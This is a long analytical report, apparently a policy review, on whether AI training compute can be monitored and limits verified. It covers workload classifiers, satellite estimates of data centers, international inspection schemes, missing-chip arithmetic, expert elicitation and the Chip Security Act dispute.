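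Billing records are also incomplete when a customer trains a model in stages at several cloud companies, because each company records only its own share. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total. Ansari adds that the records do not cover developers that own their chips. Some of the largest developers, such as Google, are also cloud companies and would be reporting on themselves.

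### Recognizing training from a chip's activity

A billing record can show that a customer had 20,000 chips for 90 days, but not whether the chips were used to train one model, train fifty or answer requests from the public. Workload classifiers are programs designed to distinguish these uses through measurements such as power use and memory traffic.

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy "at distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". Ansari's readiness rating uses the same figure but describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training. The original experiment, reported by Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, instead tested whether a classifier could tell which type of neural network a job was training. Its 3,430 labeled jobs came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload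 Classification Challenge* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), who ran common models themselves on a university cluster. All the jobs were AI training, so the experiment did not test whether the classifier could distinguish training from other workloads.

The data also came from a cooperative setting. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers use more varied software and hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if an alarm leads to a report to a regulator. Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided their data by chip instead of by job, so recordings from the same job could have been in both the training and test data. This would make the accuracy look better than it was.

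Three studies in 2026 tested the distinction that regulators need, between training and other work, and included attempts to disguise training.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The chip's own readings | Current measured by an external probe | Current measured by an external probe |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | One H200 | One H200 |
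| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Hardest disguise not seen before | 43% detected | 48 to 88% detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Main condition | Nobody can falsify the readings | An inspector can fit and guard the probe | The recording of permitted work is complete and honest |

Rahman and Tajdari used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report once a second without slowing down. A cloud company can collect these from its customers' chips, but a regulator can't rely on them if the suspect owns the chips and controls the reporting software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by using a probe around the chip's power cable. The disguises they tested cut training speed by 28 to 69%, which would lengthen a 90-day run to between 125 and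 293 days.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that one disguise was the hardest to detect, then added a rule that raised its detection rate to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule after finding that weakness, the higher rate is little evidence about disguises that nobody has tried yet.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor built only from a recording of permitted work. It flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In a day of testing, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. An incomplete recording caused constant alarms, which an inspector would notice, but a recording contaminated by training could make the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

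These results are much stronger evidence than the 95% figure, but they come from at most eight chips at a time, and the training runs were mainly supervised training and fine-tuning. It remains uncertain how well the classifiers would recognize reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do in ordinary use.

### False alarms when training is rare

Workload classifiers have the same problem with false alarms as the earlier check on 100,000 chips, because frontier training is rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 2% of which are frontier training. Its classifier flags 95% of the frontier training jobs (sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (specificity).

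| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 frontier training jobs | 190 | 10 |
| 9,800 other jobs | 490 | 9,310 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28%, are correct. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Even at those rates, only about 40% of alarms would be correct. This problem would not show up in their test data, because 62% of the runs were training.

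Billing data can help rule out jobs that are too small to matter. If only 400 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chips for frontier training, and these included all 200 real cases, the 95% classifier would flag 190 of the real cases and 10 of the other jobs, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. Heim and colleagues recommend combining such a filter with customers' declarations and further investigation of unclear cases.

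Continuous monitoring of individual chips produces more false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if it held, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms every hour. Inspectors would have to combine evidence from many chips before acting.

### Finding and sizing data centers from outside

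A government may need to estimate another country's computing power without help from developers or cloud companies. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list sources it could use without the other country's consent, including satellite images, heat, energy use, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers. Finding a site, estimating its size and knowing what it runs are separate tasks, and few sources help with all three.

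| Evidence | Finding the site | Estimating its size | Knowing what it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good for large sites with visible equipment | Often within a factor of 1.4 | No |
| Heat images | Can reveal a site that is visually concealed | Roughly | No |
| Building and air quality permits | Sometimes before construction | Planned size, which may change | No |
| Electricity data | If the observer can get grid records | Roughly | Not without other evidence |
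| Chip purchases and customs records | Usually only the buyer or region | Number of chips, if records are complete | No |

Epoch AI finds sites through news, company statements, permits and satellite images. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help to distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Researchers then identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity, and then into IT power, the power available to the computing equipment:

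IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity.

Epoch AI reports that its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates it had for comparison. It had adjusted the model to fit those other estimates, however, so the comparison is not an independent test. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. The model once gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in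 Wisconsin because the researchers had misidentified the equipment on it.

Other observers may find the estimates hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, according to *Data centers*. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 78%. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so the missing share doesn't measure how much satellites fail to see. But it acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts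 therefore still needs a test, such as a search of a region where researchers already know every data center.

Permits are also less available in some countries, and in China substations are often inside buildings. Even in the United States, Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### From megawatts to FLOP

An observer who knows a site's power can estimate its number of chips and then its possible training compute. Suppose that a site has an estimated IT power of 100 megawatts and uses H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each. The rest of the server and the network need power too. Multiplying by 1.74, a factor that Epoch AI uses for some servers, gives about 1.22 kilowatts per chip:

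100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.22 ≈ 82,000 chips.

The table shows how the uncertainty affects the estimate of the compute the site could supply in 90 days. It uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for power and an assumed range for utilization.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 71 MW | 100 MW | 140 MW |
| Chips | 59,000 | 82,000 | 115,000 |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Compute in 90 days | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

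The high estimate is more than three times the low one, even though the observer knows the type of chip. Images rarely show the chip type, so Epoch AI usually infers it from records of which companies own which chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site supports the equivalent of about 840 H100s per megawatt now and projects almost 2,300 in 2028, as newer chips arrive. If the chips in the example were better than H100s by the ratio between those two figures, the high estimate would be 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, almost nine times the low one. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, so the likely range is narrower.

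The result is the amount of compute the site could have supplied, and a training run there might have used all of it or none. The page on Omaha describes Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as a "speculative" user of the site. Power readings would show whether the chips were busy, but other scientific computing can also use a lot of power for long periods. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

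A site's size alone also rarely rules out a large training run. Under the central assumptions, the 100-megawatt site could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half days. A 10-megawatt site would need 35 days and a 1-megawatt site about a year. To rule out such a run from site size alone, an observer would therefore have to find sites well below the size that satellites are said to detect reliably. A higher threshold would be easier to monitor this way, because even the 100-megawatt site would need almost a year to reach 10^27 FLOP.

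### What makes detection harder

Finished models run on the same kinds of chips used to train them, so a large data center is not in itself evidence that a company is training a new model. A company can move chips from running models for customers to training without changing anything visible in overhead images. Detecting that change requires access to the chips, their power supply or the operator's records.

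A developer may also train one model at several sites. This does not reduce the total demand for chips and electricity, so observers can still detect that demand from purchase records. But each site is smaller, and observers may not know that the sites are being used to train the same model. Companies with fast private links between large data centers can split training this way more easily, though their sites are also easier to find.

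Training over the ordinary internet has so far been a smaller concern. One of the largest public demonstrations is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that its developers reported in early 2026 had been trained in this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula for dense models, that took

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about one-twentieth of the European threshold and less than 1% of the 20,000-chip run described earlier. The demonstration shows that a fairly large model does not need a single large site. It does not show that developers could train a frontier model this way at a reasonable cost, or without leaving traces on the network.

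Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold can miss capable models. But as frontier training grows, the same threshold also covers more models. Ansari reports that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The higher threshold would keep the rules focused on the largest models but exempt a later model that reached today's frontier capabilities with less compute.

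A regulator concerned with a particular dangerous capability would instead have to lower the threshold over time, and smaller sites would then matter more. Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today and the requirement halves every year. After three years, the capability would take 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 1-megawatt site that now needs about a year would need 44 days with the same chips.

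## Assessing whether limits on AI training can be verified between states

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, each government would have to show the other that its declared data centers stayed within the limit and that it had no large undeclared ones. Each would want to do this without revealing its model weights, code or military uses of AI.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that each declared model came from the computation its developer described, and check that the model, data and code follow the rules. They also have to account for the use of all known data centers, and establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

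The need for secrecy makes verification harder, because the inspecting state may also try to steal information. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which both governments have the world's best hackers, the inspected state is trying to cheat, and the inspecting state is trying to steal model weights through the monitoring equipment.

A state that secretly breaks an agreement usually wants to keep appearing compliant, which gives inspectors an advantage because they need to catch it only once. But a failed check can also result from a malfunction. Cankaya warns that a state could pass off cheating as a malfunction, and that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as cheating. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks, but the working paper does not specify a procedure.

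### Shavit's scheme

The scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023 works as follows:

1. Firmware interrupts each chip at random moments and copies the part of a model's weights then in its memory. The owner keeps this snapshot, and the chip records its hash. The random timing prevents the owner from swapping in other weights just before a snapshot.
2. An international directory lists who owns each chip. Inspectors pick chips from it at random, check their serial numbers, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering. A state that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centers can send the chips to a neutral site.
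3. For each hash, the developer submits a hashed training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. It has to do this even for small training runs, because a fragment of the weights does not reveal how large the run was.
4. The developer enters the full transcript into a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. Software there replays parts of the training, checks that the transcript leads to the recorded weights, and tests whether the run followed the rules. Inspectors learn only the result.

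Shavit estimated the staff needed to find a run of about 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips, each capable of 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. To perform that much computation in 30 days, a developer would need at least 1,270 chips. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 1,210 of them would have at least one by the end. The chance of picking one of these at random would be about 0.012%. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to examine

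ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00012) ≈ 19,000 chips per month,

or about 232,000 per year. If one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

The estimate needs two adjustments, but they roughly cancel out, so it is a reasonable guide to how much sampling is needed. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit can't show a violation, so the 90% chance applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit. Enforcing the limit itself would take about twice as many inspectors. But Shavit also assumed that the developer's chips worked at full speed. At 40% utilization, the developer would need two and a half times as many chips, which would make the run easier to find.

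Finding enough inspectors is a smaller obstacle to verification than making the checks reliable. In 2023, nobody had a reliable way to tell a genuine training transcript from a forged one, and the later method of Choi and colleagues remains unproven. Inspectors could make forgeries easier to detect by keeping some of their tests secret, since the developer has to commit to a transcript before facing them.

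The scheme also would not cover many older chips, which lack the security features it needs. Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish training from the climate modeling and other scientific work that some AI chips run, so some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then say only that no illegal training had happened on the chips they were allowed to monitor.

### Later studies and what they assume

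Later researchers disagreed about how much governments could do before anyone solved these problems. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit data centers immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Inspectors would track chips rather than search for secret data centers, because distributed training lets many small sites work as one and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

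Cameras show where the chips are, but to check what they compute, inspectors would need stronger methods, such as replaying some of the work or limiting the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research. Their conclusion that verification is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon" depends on governments being willing to open their data centers to rivals.

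Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, start from four pessimistic assumptions:

- developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency
- better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve
- militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work
- future treaties may have to cover even that secret work

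Under these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware in their data centers and build a shared data center that both sides had checked, where software could examine sensitive records without revealing them.

The same report finds that states could verify "many AI agreements" today, but these are mainly agreements to share knowledge, transfer chips or pool resources, not to limit training. The report's assumptions are also pessimistic only about technology and secrecy. Its conclusion about training limits still assumes five years of serious effort, which a government might not make without an agreement to justify it.

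Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices outside the chips: network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. States could start using the other three with little preparation.

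The value of using several layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 50% chance of detecting a secret training run. If the layers were independent, a run would escape all six 1.6% of the time, and would escape the three that need no new technology 12.5% of the time. The real figure for these three could be much higher, because a small, loyal team might neither report the project nor admit to it in interviews. Baker and colleagues describe the three layers' effectiveness as unclear.

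Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. It would work in four stages:

1. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, and send inspectors only hashes of it.
2. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the inspected state enters the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center.
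3. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data and replay the work.
4. A result leaves the building only if the computers agree, and both sides see it.

The states have to trust only simple optical parts that both can examine, such as fiber splitters, and not each other's chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports the replay stage by showing that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know certain details of the original run.

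The target of weeks or months is a design requirement and does not come from a trial. Cankaya lists basic open questions, including what traffic enters and leaves an AI data center and how to install the taps securely. The taps also suit inference better than training, in which chips exchange far more data. To monitor training, inspectors would have to put the whole cluster behind the taps or sample its much faster internal links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes one such tap but leaves the replay and the physical monitoring needed to prevent secret transmitters to other researchers.

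These studies are less independent than they seem. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the six-layer study. Scher, Thiergart and Cankaya wrote their papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The studies' shared conclusion that verification is possible in principle is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

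### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

| Assumption | Where the studies rely on it | What fails if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors have access | Scher and Thiergart's visits and cameras; Cankaya's guarded data centers | States could not start soon, except with whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Chips report honestly | Shavit's snapshots; the on-chip layer in Baker and colleagues' study | Inspectors could not rely on the chips' own records, though Cankaya's taps might still work |
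| There is time to prepare | Harack and colleagues' five years | An agreement needed next year would depend mostly on visits, cameras and informants |
| Few chips are undeclared | Any conclusion about a state's total training | Declared sites could obey the limit while a hidden one broke it |
| Dangerous training still takes many chips | Shavit's focus on large runs; Baker and colleagues' focus on thousands of chips used for months | Runs below the limit could produce dangerous models |
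| Others respond to violations | Deterrence in every scheme | A state could accept being caught |

The assumption researchers have tried hardest to avoid is that chips can be trusted. Shavit expected that owners could undermine a chip's security but thought most attacks would leave damage for inspectors to find. The cheap attacks of 2025 are a reason to test that expectation again. Cankaya's design does not rely on trusted chips, but it needs guards, cameras and sensors around the data center, so a state that refuses access could not use it as a substitute.

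Algorithmic progress would affect Shavit's conclusion more than that of Harack and colleagues. If a dangerous model could be trained with a tenth of the compute, Shavit's inspectors would have to examine about ten times as many chips to find the training run. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme for rapid progress and for training spread over small sites, but more sites would need the special hardware, which would make their five-year timeline harder to meet.

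A country must also be able to respond to a violation in time. In Gan's illustrative model of a pause, the agreement holds while the leading country has at least 6.89 months to respond to a secret advance. A rival that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, because its computing power keeps growing. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan applies this to Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, where cheaper monitoring alone would sustain the pause for only about half of that period.

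### If 1% of chips are missing

Inspectors might account for 99% of the world's AI chips and consider the result a success. If the world had 20 million chips, an illustrative total, 200,000 would still be missing. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilization, they could perform

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

in a year. That is 25 times the limit of 10^26, which is also the highest threshold in current regulation, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers. It is about 1,000 times Shavit's figure for Google's PaLM, the largest completed training run in the 2023 study. It is also about 20 times Shavit's projection for an efficiently trained model with a trillion weights, and a fifth of the projection for one with ten trillion.

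The table shows how accurate the accounting would have to be for different limits.

| Limit | Time for 200,000 chips to reach it | Chips that could reach it in a year | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 35 hours | 790 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 14.5 days | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 145 days | 79,000 | 0.4% |

Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.96% of all chips to rule out a secret year-long run of 10^26 FLOP by counting alone. That run would need 7,900 chips, which would draw a little under 10 megawatts by the earlier estimate for H100s. They could fit in a single site smaller than the data centers that satellites can reportedly find reliably. With 200,000 missing chips, a state could finish the run between two monthly inspections.

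Random checks would help if the missing chips were in the directory. If 7,900 of 20 million registered chips were missing, about 7,600 checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was gone. At Shavit's rate, eight inspectors could do this in a year. But a chip that left the factory before the directory existed, or that someone diverted before registration, would never appear in the sample. Inspectors would have to compare the directory with factory output, and a 1% error in the records of past production would be as large as the number of missing chips.

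Records can have gaps without any cheating, because owners scrap chips, lose them and make clerical mistakes. If the parties treated every missing chip as a violation, ordinary errors could end the agreement, but a tolerance of 1% would permit a training run far above the limit. The parties could set a much smaller tolerance for each owner and require an investigation when an owner exceeds it, as Shavit suggests for owners who report losing many chips.

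The calculation may overstate what a cheating state could do, because it assumes that all the missing chips work on one training run at normal efficiency. That would be difficult if they were spread over small sites with slow connections. The state would also need power, spare parts and staff who kept the secret. But MIRI estimates that less than $4 billion of hardware, arranged in small groups, could exceed 10^26 FLOP. It calls such costs unappealing but not prohibitive for those with an incentive to develop frontier AI. Newer chips than those in the example would also allow more training with the same number missing.

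### Limits on research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that restricts research as well as chips, because better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute alone. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that states could use to verify the research restrictions. It does not specify which research a treaty should ban.

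Counting chips is much less useful here. The paper cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. A single chip from the previous example could perform that many operations in 29 days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight such chips in the world.

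Compute monitoring still has some value, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret laboratory would eventually want to test its ideas at scale, and the largest clusters would probably be monitored. If inspectors reviewed the training code on those clusters for unfamiliar methods, the laboratory could not easily exploit its discoveries there. It could still use a secret data center, which Scher considers the hardest problem for research restrictions.

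The mechanisms depend on who might break the rules:

| Possible violator | Most useful mechanisms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A secret state project | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | Inspectors may not know that the project exists |
| An established AI company | Automated review of its code, and monitoring of what its models are asked to do | Inspectors must confirm that the review covers everything |
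| Academics and small groups | Monitoring of public research, and legal penalties | Their experiments may need very few chips |

Whistleblower programs need no new technology. Scher suggests modeling them on the American financial regulation program that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is a fairly small number to watch. Making the research illegal would discourage many of them, and Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1 to 10% of its previous level. That guess depends on credible enforcement, including in states whose governments might be running the banned projects.

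Automated research could remove much of this advantage. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need few human researchers, so fewer people might report it or reveal it in an interview. Inspectors could restrict approved chips to models that cannot do such research, but Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A state with a capable model and a hidden data center could also continue the research without inspectors seeing it.

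Stricter monitoring of people would also have drawbacks that chip inspections do not. Several of the 28 mechanisms involve searching researchers' files, recording their activity on work computers or reviewing their papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A state might reject the mechanisms for that reason even if they worked, and a state that accepted them might intend to use them for purposes other than verification.

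## Using expert judgment and industry-held knowledge

Much of the information a feasibility study needs is private. Chip makers do not publish their full circuit designs, production plans or unrepaired security flaws, and they keep customer contracts confidential. Even a government may have incomplete information. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), the sales to Megaspeed that Nvidia disclosed to the US government came up about 50,000 chips short.

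Researchers fill gaps in published evidence by asking experts, but few people know both hardware security and AI policy. Those who know most about a particular chip usually work for its manufacturer, which may forbid them to discuss it and may lose money if a regulator adopts the mechanism being studied. Academics can speak more freely but may not know what the manufacturer plans to build. Researchers who cite expert opinion should therefore state whom they consulted, what they asked and how far the experts agreed.

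### What each method can support

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interviews | Discovering problems the researcher had not thought of | Each expert answers different questions, so nobody can compare the answers |
| Workshop | Combining knowledge from several specialties | Senior or confident participants can sway the others |
| Reviewer comments | Catching errors in a draft | Readers rarely learn what the reviewers objected to |
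| Survey | Showing how opinion divides on the same question | Results depend on the wording and on who replies |
| Structured elicitation | Numerical estimates with a stated uncertainty | Needs test questions with known answers |

A follow-up to the IAPS paper on chip location illustrates the limits of interviews. It names seven professors whose interviews informed it, but warns readers not to treat the text as a statement of the professors' views. Readers therefore cannot tell which claims the professors supported or whether any objected. Four of the seven also co-wrote papers it cites, so the interviews are not fully independent of the cited research. RAND's study of weight security was more informative because it described how widely its interviewees disagreed.

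Structured elicitation is more demanding. Each expert gives a range that should have, say, a 90% chance of containing the true value. The organizers mix in calibration questions whose answers they know but the experts should not. For example, they might ask how many months passed between Google's announcement of OpenTitan and its first validated chips (51).

A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of every ten true answers. An expert whose ranges contain only four out of ten is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would score four or lower about once in 7,000 attempts. A score of seven is much weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated expert would score seven or lower about 7% of the time. In Cooke's classical model, a method used in nuclear safety studies, organizers give more weight to experts whose ranges were both accurate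 and narrow.

This method would be hard to apply to chip governance. Few comparable hardware projects have finished, and the best-qualified experts may remember how long each took instead of estimating it. Experts who are well calibrated on past projects may also misjudge a new kind of device. The published lead times for hardware changes are their authors' own judgments, made without calibration questions, which is a reason to treat them as informed guesses.

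### The August 2024 workshop

In August 2024, the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on governance functions in AI hardware for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The center is a nonprofit whose affiliated Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act. Ten participants wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* and thanked ten others by name. Six of the ten writers were academics at universities in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands. The others worked or studied at organizations including RAND, Oxford University, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, and none of the ten listed a chip maker as an employer.

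Several participants had already proposed the mechanisms under discussion. James Petrie had designed a licensing scheme, and Gabriel Kulp had led a RAND report that proposed licensing and fixed groups of chips. Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, two of the people thanked, had co-written CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. They knew the designs well, but because of their involvement, the workshop's favorable view does not independently confirm their earlier work.

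The paper lists "open research questions" for each mechanism, 24 in total, but records no votes, individual estimates or dissenting statements. One question is how accurately a regulator could locate chips in different parts of the world. The list doesn't show whether all the participants thought that nobody knew the answer or, say, half of them thought that existing research had settled it. A funder might commission new experiments in the first case and a review of existing results in the second.

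The paper concludes that four mechanisms look especially promising: verifiable records of training and inference, verifiable cluster configurations, location checks and offline licensing. It does not rate their feasibility. It judges that major changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production, and therefore puts a high value on methods that also work on existing chips.

They also noted that engineers have not extensively tested existing protections against tampering on high-performance AI chips, a gap that more discussion among academics could not fill. Such tests may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation. They suggested starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The workshop therefore provides evidence about which research is worth funding, but not evidence that any of the four mechanisms would work against a particular adversary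 by a particular date.

### When experts mean different things

Suppose researchers ask six experts how many years it would take to deploy a license check in new AI chips, and the answers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 10. The median is 2.5. A policymaker might conclude that most of the experts expect the check to be ready in two or three years.

But the experts may have understood "deployed" differently. The researchers could define it as when chips with the license check provide half of the world's AI computing power, and then ask each expert a follow-up question: "How many years after a decision to proceed will the first of these chips go on sale, and how many years until they provide half of all AI computing power?" The table shows invented replies.

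| Expert | First answer | What the expert meant by "deployed" | Years to first sale | Years to half of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A laboratory prototype | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | First chips on sale | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | A laboratory prototype | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | First chips on sale | 3 | 5 |
| E | 6 | Half of computing power | 4 | 6 |
| F | 10 | Nearly all computing power | 4 | 6 |

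In this case the six experts largely agree. Their estimates for half of computing power range from four to six years, with a median of 5.5. A government that relied on the original median of 2.5 years would have planned for a date earlier than any of the experts expected.

If the new estimates still ranged from one to ten years, the disagreement would be real. Averaging them would hide the reasons for it, so the researchers should then ask each expert which stage would take longest and why. The expert who said ten years might be too cautious, or might know of a problem with certification that the other five had never encountered.

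### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Ambiguous questions also explain part of the dispute over whether companies could comply with the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026).

This is good evidence that the association opposed the bill, but weak evidence of a technical obstacle, because "potentially infeasible" is compatible with almost any test result. The statement covers only on-chip mechanisms, while the bill would also accept site inspections and sworn statements. The claim that the mechanisms were "untested" is easier to check, because Nvidia and other developers had already demonstrated location checks. An Nvidia official said the company's software would be as precise as other internet-based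 services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). But the association was right in one sense, because nobody had publicly tested such software against dishonest owners.

Transformer reports that in July 2025 the association and other industry groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before it passed a law. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* calls such requests a delaying tactic, arguing that the groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology does not work. This criticism is fair when the demand is for proof at global scale. It is less persuasive when the demand is for proof that the technology resists cheating, because a hired team could test that on a few machines before Congress required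 anything.

The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". If the quotation is accurate, it is better evidence than the association's statement, because Nvidia knows its own chips and had a commercial reason not to concede the point. But it supports only the claim that engineers could build the software, not that a regulator could rely on it.

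Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately conceded that the company could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, which neither confirms nor refutes his account. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster had an interest in presenting it as practical. Infobae reports that he also did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily. The answer might have revealed an obstacle or a commercial motive.

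Former congressional staffers remember a different message. They told the news site Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia had described the location requirement as impossible. According to Freedom Bunker's account, they said the company had claimed that tracking would take entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool. Nvidia's representatives may have changed their minds, discussed different versions of the requirement or told each office what suited the company. Both accounts are recollections of private conversations, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

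Nvidia later provided stronger evidence on one point when it required some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which showed that it considered the software usable at real sites. This makes it hard to argue that the software needs entirely new technology, but it does not show whether smugglers could fool the software. When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking in October, the company replied that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, which bears on whether tracking is necessary but not on whether it would work.

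Not all of the industry shared the association's view. In June 2026, six companies told congressional leaders that the bill would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Their letter is evidence that some companies expected to benefit.

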